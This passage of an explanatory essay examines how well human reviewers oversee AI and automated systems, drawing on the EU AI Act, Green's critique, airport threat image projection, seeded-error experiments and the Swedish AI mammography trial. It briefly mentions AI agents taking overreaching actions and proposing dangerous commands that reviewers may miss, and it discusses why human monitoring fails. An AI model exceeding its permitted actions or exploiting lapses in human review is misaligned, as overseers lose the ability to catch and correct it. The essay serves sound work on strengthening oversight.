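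Most of the AI Act's rules began to apply on August 2, 2026, but those for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate, they will apply from August 2, 2028. The law firm Cooley says the regulation that postponed them came into force on July 27, 2026.

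Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. Companies preparing for Article 14 therefore still lack a harmonised standard on human oversight.

### Green's critique and the replies to it

In 2022, Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argued that people are generally unable to do what these policies ask of them. He also argued that the promise of human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, and for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause.

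A review that stops some errors can still increase harm in the way Green describes. Suppose an agency will adopt an algorithm only if fewer than 1% of its final decisions are wrong. The algorithm is wrong 4% of the time, but the agency adopts it because it assumes that reviewers will catch 80% of the errors, leaving 0.8% of decisions wrong. If the reviewers actually catch 20%, then 3.2% of decisions are wrong, and the agency is using an algorithm it would have rejected if it hadn't overestimated the reviewers.

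Green proposes moving the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and give evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the plan and decide whether to approve it.

Mitchell and colleagues cite Green and share much of his skepticism, but they think oversight can be made effective. They blame much of the failure on the design of current agents. In their view, developers could design agents around what the overseer needs to understand, and organisations could protect overseers' attention and skills.

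The evidence partly supports Mitchell and colleagues, because detection varies widely with the conditions. Anthropic's testers caught few dangerous commands, but the people in Yan's experiment caught most of an agent's overreaching actions, so it is hard to argue that people can't do the task. However, Mitchell and colleagues haven't shown that better design can keep detection high for months when errors are rare and the reviewer has other work to do.

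They also give a reason why checking a system before adoption can't replace oversight while it runs. An agent can take too many different sequences of actions to list in advance, and testing long sequences is expensive. Green's proposal is therefore easier to apply to a program that produces one kind of risk score than to an agent that can run almost any command. But the difficulty of testing agents in advance shows only that human oversight would be valuable if it worked, and gives no reason to expect that people can provide it.

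Green and Mitchell and colleagues differ less on what an organisation should do than on how hopeful they are about the result. Green would not let an agency rely on reviewers without evidence that they catch errors, and an agency would need the same evidence to show that Mitchell and colleagues' proposals had worked. If the agency in the example had measured a detection rate of 20%, it would have known that 3.2% of its decisions would be wrong. It could then have improved the review and measured again, or rejected the algorithm.

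## Ways to keep reviewers effective and to test whether they are

Airport security screeners almost never see a real bomb, so software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. This method, called threat image projection, is a well-established use of seeded errors, which are known errors that an organisation places among real cases. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to suggestions about radar monitors and industrial inspectors that Donald Broadbent mentioned in 1964.

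Seeded errors do no harm and leave the system as reliable as before, so they avoid the drawback that led Bainbridge to reject a computer that fails more often.

### Threat image projection

Threat image projection software adds fictional weapons to the X-ray images of 1% to 4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software put it there. If it did, the screener has to inspect the image again without the fictional weapon, since the bag could also contain a real one. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who miss too many fictional weapons, and some airports tie rewards or penalties to how many they detect.

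*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the method, compared with airports that did not. Screeners also found the work more engaging. Outside researchers can't check much of this because the performance data are classified.

A good score on fictional weapons is useful only if it predicts how well a screener detects real ones. Some of the fictional images look artificial, and Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that this could undermine the method. At one airport, screeners judged about a third of the images unrealistic. Screeners could learn to recognize the fakes without getting better at recognizing weapons.

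Buser and colleagues compared 474 screeners' scores on fictional weapons with their results in nearly 1,200 covert tests at a European airport, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The scores predicted how screeners did in the covert tests. Earlier research had found a modest correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another, so the scores are informative but can't replace covert tests.

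The scores also depend on luck, since some pictures are harder than others. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fictional weapons per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between scores reflected real differences between people. That held only when screeners missed more than 10% of the weapons on average, because good and poor screeners score about the same on easy pictures. Experts on testing recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, before a score affects someone's job. According to the standard formula, which fit the airport's data, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 pictures per person, and reaching 0.9 would take about 390.

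### Whether seeded errors help people find real ones

Becker and colleagues tested seeding in the laboratory. In their first experiment, 102 students searched displays of Ls for a T. Each student completed two parts, and half did them in the opposite order. One part had 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. The other part was the same except for 50 extra displays with feedback. For 50 students, the extra displays all contained a T and were scattered among the rest. For the other 52, the extra displays were grouped in the middle, and half contained a T.

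The researchers measured performance only on the original displays. Both groups found more of the rare targets when they also saw the extra displays. The two arrangements worked about equally well, and false alarms stayed rare.

The next experiment showed that the benefit was narrow. In it, 160 people looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how often each letter appeared in the extra displays, called probe trials. When all the probes contained one letter, people became better at finding that letter but not the other. In an eye-tracking experiment, overall detection rose from 68% to 76%, but people did not inspect more of each display. They looked first at items that resembled the letter they had seen most often in the probes, which may explain why the benefit was narrow.

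In a final experiment, probes helped even when people weren't told whether they were right, so the main benefit seems to come from making a target feel more common. But the letter that appeared in just a fifth of the probes became easier to find only when people received feedback, which is a good reason for an organisation to tell reviewers about the seeded errors they miss.

Probes made up a sixth of the displays in Becker and colleagues' first experiment and a quarter in the others, more than would be practical for most organisations. But where real errors are very rare, even a few seeded ones greatly increase the share of actions that are wrong. The ideal reviewer with a *d′* of 2 who considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm catches 44% of errors when 0.1% of actions are wrong. If seeding raises that share to 2%, and the reviewer treats seeded errors as real, detection rises to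 91%, but the reviewer also rejects 26% of sound actions instead of 1.6%. Letter searches produced no such increase in false alarms, but harder judgments might.

The narrow benefit of seeding errors is a serious problem when a system's next failure is unlike its last. An organisation can seed only the errors it has thought of, and many of those will be copies of past failures. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of errors that resemble the seeded ones and 30% of unfamiliar errors. If half of the real errors are unfamiliar, reviewers catch 55% overall. Once engineers have fixed the familiar errors, reviewers catch only 30% of the remaining real errors but still 80% of the seeded ones.

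Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommend a large library of threats that represents what screeners need to find. Such a library is easier to build for guns and knives than for the mistakes of future AI agents. Varied examples might still help. In the experiment that inspired Becker and colleagues, detection improved even though the seeded guns and knives were not the same ones that appeared as real targets. An organisation could also ask people who haven't seen its existing library to invent new errors, and reserve some for testing so that reviewers never practise on them.

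### Measuring the detection rate

Because the organisation knows where the seeded errors are, it can estimate the detection rate, *h*, without waiting for real ones to cause harm. If reviewers see *n* seeded errors, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*h*(1 − *h*)/*n*)

The table shows roughly how many seeded errors this requires:

| Detection rate | For a margin of 10 percentage points | For a margin of 5 points |
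|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96 | 384 |
| 80% | 61 | 246 |
| 90% | 35 | 138 |

A team that reviews 100 actions a day and adds one seeded error daily would have 96 seeded errors in about three months. If 0.1% of the system's actions were wrong, 96 real errors would take more than two and a half years to occur, and the team would have to find every one that its reviewers missed. Several reviewers can share the 96 seeded errors if the organisation wants only the team's average, but it would then know little about any individual reviewer.

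Seeded errors also help show why rejections are falling. If reviewers still catch 80% of the seeded errors, the system has probably improved, but if they now catch only 40%, they are probably missing more real errors too.

The estimated detection rate describes review while errors are being seeded. If the organisation tests its reviewers for three months and then stops, errors become rarer and detection may fall below the measured rate. The organisation also needs to count how often reviewers reject sound actions, because someone who rejected everything would catch every seeded error. Seeded actions have to be harmless if a reviewer approves them. In Anthropic's trial, for example, the dangerous commands would not have run even if approved.

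### Breaks and rotation

Breaks mainly counter the vigilance decrement. In the European Union, airport screeners may inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time before they rest for 10 minutes or move to another checkpoint job, such as searching bags by hand. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, thinks the limit probably comes from laboratory vigilance research rather than studies of baggage screening.

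Buser and colleagues tested the effect of breaks by having two groups of screeners inspect images for an hour in a laboratory. One group took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes, and the other worked without stopping. Breaks had no effect on performance, but the screeners who worked without stopping did equally well throughout the hour, so there was no decline for breaks to prevent.

In a four-month field study, screeners worked in sessions of up to 60 minutes in a quiet room away from the checkpoint. The share of fictional weapons they detected fell over a session only when they had many images to inspect per minute. CASRA (2018), a Swiss center for security research, describes an earlier airport study in which detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. Buser suggests that sessions could last 30 to 40 minutes. However, session lengths varied in the field study, and screeners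 who found long sessions hard may have stopped sooner, which would make long sessions look safer than they are.

These results suggest that a slower queue may help reviewers more than a shorter shift. Rotating reviewers also doesn't change how rarely they see errors. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation for people who oversee AI agents, but someone who takes over halfway through a long task must first work out what the agent has already done.

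### Returning the task to manual control

If people watch automation less closely the longer it works well, an organisation could have them do the task by hand from time to time, which might also preserve their skill. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy suggested in 1996 that moving tasks between person and machine could improve monitoring, according to *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues.

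Bailey and colleagues tested whether it helps to time switches between automatic and manual control to the person's state of mind. Forty students kept a target centered, managed a resource and watched an automated system for failures. For half of them, a computer switched the target task between the two modes based on the electrical activity in their brains. Each of the others received the same schedule of switches as one of those students, regardless of their own brain activity.

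The two groups' performance did not differ significantly. But both had periods of manual control, so the experiment can't show whether such periods help. The students also never took over the task in which the failures occurred.

In a second experiment, half of the students could turn on the automation for ten seconds by pressing a button. They managed the resource less well and reported a higher workload than students whose automation came on at the same times without their having to choose. Deciding when to hand over a task adds work, so a fixed schedule may be better than leaving the choice to a busy reviewer.

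In the 1993 flight simulation, people who had neglected the automated gauges caught more faults once the automation was off. Manual periods would be worthwhile only if the improvement lasted after the automation came back on. An organisation could check this by comparing how many seeded errors reviewers catch in the weeks before and after a period of manual work.

### Prompts that require more than a click

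Vance and colleagues found that changing a prompt's appearance slows habituation, but a reviewer who notices a prompt may still not examine the action it describes.

Forcing people to slow down may not help much, because similar measures have mostly failed against the low-prevalence effect. Becker and colleagues list several. Making people wait before they could answer did not eliminate the effect, so approval buttons that stay inactive for a few seconds may not either. Showing half of the items at a time did not reduce it, and neither did an eye tracker that pointed out the areas a person had not yet looked at. Recording people on video improved their detection overall, but rarity still increased misses as much as before.

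Changing the question worked better. When Taylor and colleagues asked people to choose the item that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether a target was present, the low-prevalence effect disappeared. But people then choose an item in every display, even those with no target. Gillies and Kosovicheva tried to solve this by asking people to choose the most suspicious item and then say whether it was a target, but the effect returned in the yes-or-no answer.

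By analogy, a prompt could ask a developer to mark the riskiest part of a command before approving it. The developer might mark the right part and approve the command anyway. The marks could still help another person or an automated check decide which commands to examine more closely.

Mitchell and colleagues want agents to slow users down only at strategic points. That seems sensible, because an extra question on every prompt would soon become routine too. They also note that people do not easily switch from quick, automatic thinking to careful analysis in the middle of a task, so even a well-timed question may get a careless answer.

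### Judging before seeing the system's answer

People are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before making their own, according to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite. An organisation can reduce this effect by having reviewers record a judgment before they see the AI's. It can also use the recorded judgments to measure how accurate reviewers are on their own, which it can't do from their approvals of the AI's answers.

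A reviewer who must judge each case before seeing the AI's answer does the whole job, so the AI saves little time. An organisation could limit this by asking for independent judgments on only a random sample of cases. With an AI agent, it is often unclear what the reviewer should judge in advance, since there may be many good ways to do a task. Before they see the agent's plan, developers could at least state which files the task should change.

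How much judging first helps also depends on how accurate the reviewer is. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment were less accurate on their own than the AI, so their independent opinions would have been a weak check on it.

### A second reader

If two people each catch 70% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 91%. But people may try less hard when they know someone else is doing the same job, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, describes two aviation studies in which pairs caught no more autopilot failures than people working alone. In studies using a simulated chemical plant, people checked the automation less when they had a partner, and in one of them the two partners together checked no more than one person did alone.

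Those partners worked at the same time, whereas Cymek tested people who inspected images one after the other, as readers of mammograms often do. Participants searched 320 noisy images for the letter E, which appeared in 10% of them. They worked alone, as the first inspector of a pair, or as the second. In the blinded experiment, second inspectors did not see what their partner had marked. In the nonblinded experiment, they saw marks that they believed were their partner's but that Cymek had scripted. The marks were all correct for the first three-quarters of the images and then stopped, leaving nine targets unmarked.

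The table shows the share of targets that people found. The nonblinded row covers only the last quarter:

| Experiment | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | 40% | 50% | 46% | 71% |
| Nonblinded | 36% | 44% | 34% | 67% |

In the blinded experiment, neither inspector tried less hard than people who worked alone. Inspectors who found 50% and 46% of the targets would together have found 73% if their misses had been unrelated. The pairs came close to this, so they got nearly the full benefit of a second inspection. They also spent nearly twice as long on each image and raised more false alarms. Cymek did not test whether one person with twice the time would have done as well.

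In the nonblinded experiment, second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, first inspectors spent 8.9, and people working alone spent 7.6. Second inspectors were not reliably faster than people working alone, and they found about as many of the unmarked targets. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate decline.

The analysis created the pairs by combining the results of people who had never exchanged them. The combined 67% is therefore uncertain, because real second inspectors would have seen their partner's actual marks, including any mistakes. In an earlier study in which people were also doing other tasks, second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's results put in substantially less effort. Hiding the first inspector's findings seems safer, especially when reviewers are busy.

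An AI can also be the independent reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Two radiologists and the AI did better together than the usual two radiologists.

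### The Swedish mammography trial

A large trial in Sweden provides strong evidence that people working with AI can do better than people alone. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either in the standard way, by two radiologists, or with help from an AI. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*). Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings with AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

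The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. An interim report on the first 80,000 women, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (2023), shows how sharply this separated the cases:

| Risk score | Examinations | Radiologists | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
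|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

Radiologists could see the score, and the researchers hoped to use the effect of prevalence to improve their accuracy. They expected radiologists to report doubtful findings more readily when the score was high, reducing misses, and less readily when it was low, reducing false alarms. For scores of 8 to 10, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists read the images before turning on the marks.

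The researchers told radiologists to call back every woman in the roughly 1% the AI rated riskiest, except for obvious false positives. In the interim data, radiologists called back only 39% of these women, so they did not simply follow the AI.

The trial doesn't isolate the effect of vigilance, because the two groups differed in several ways. Radiologists in the AI group had risk scores and marks, read fewer images overall, and concentrated their second readings where cancer was most common. Any of these could explain the extra cancers detected, even if everyone was equally attentive. The trial also can't show how much the radiologists added, because no group used the AI without them.

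In the standard group, the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, so the comparison also wasn't with the best possible human reading. The same arrangement led Cymek's second inspectors to spend less time than the first ones.

The gap between 80.5% and 73.8% also needs careful interpretation, because the rates count only cancers found at screening or within about two years afterwards. Screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76. The published rates imply that about 82 and 93 cancers came to light later, a difference of only 11, which could easily be due to chance. Many of the extra cancers therefore might not have been noticed within two years without AI. Finding them early could save lives, although some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, with no increase in the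 lowest-grade early cancers.

The examinations that the AI scored from 1 to 7 are the most relevant to reviewers of a highly reliable system. A radiologist who reads these knows that the AI scored them as low-risk and finds a cancer only once in about 5,000 examinations. The interim report doesn't give the number of cancers missed in this group, so it can't show how well radiologists catch the AI's mistakes. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely on the AI too much once studies show that it is safe. A screening program could check for this by occasionally giving radiologists mammograms with known cancers that the AI had scored as low-risk.
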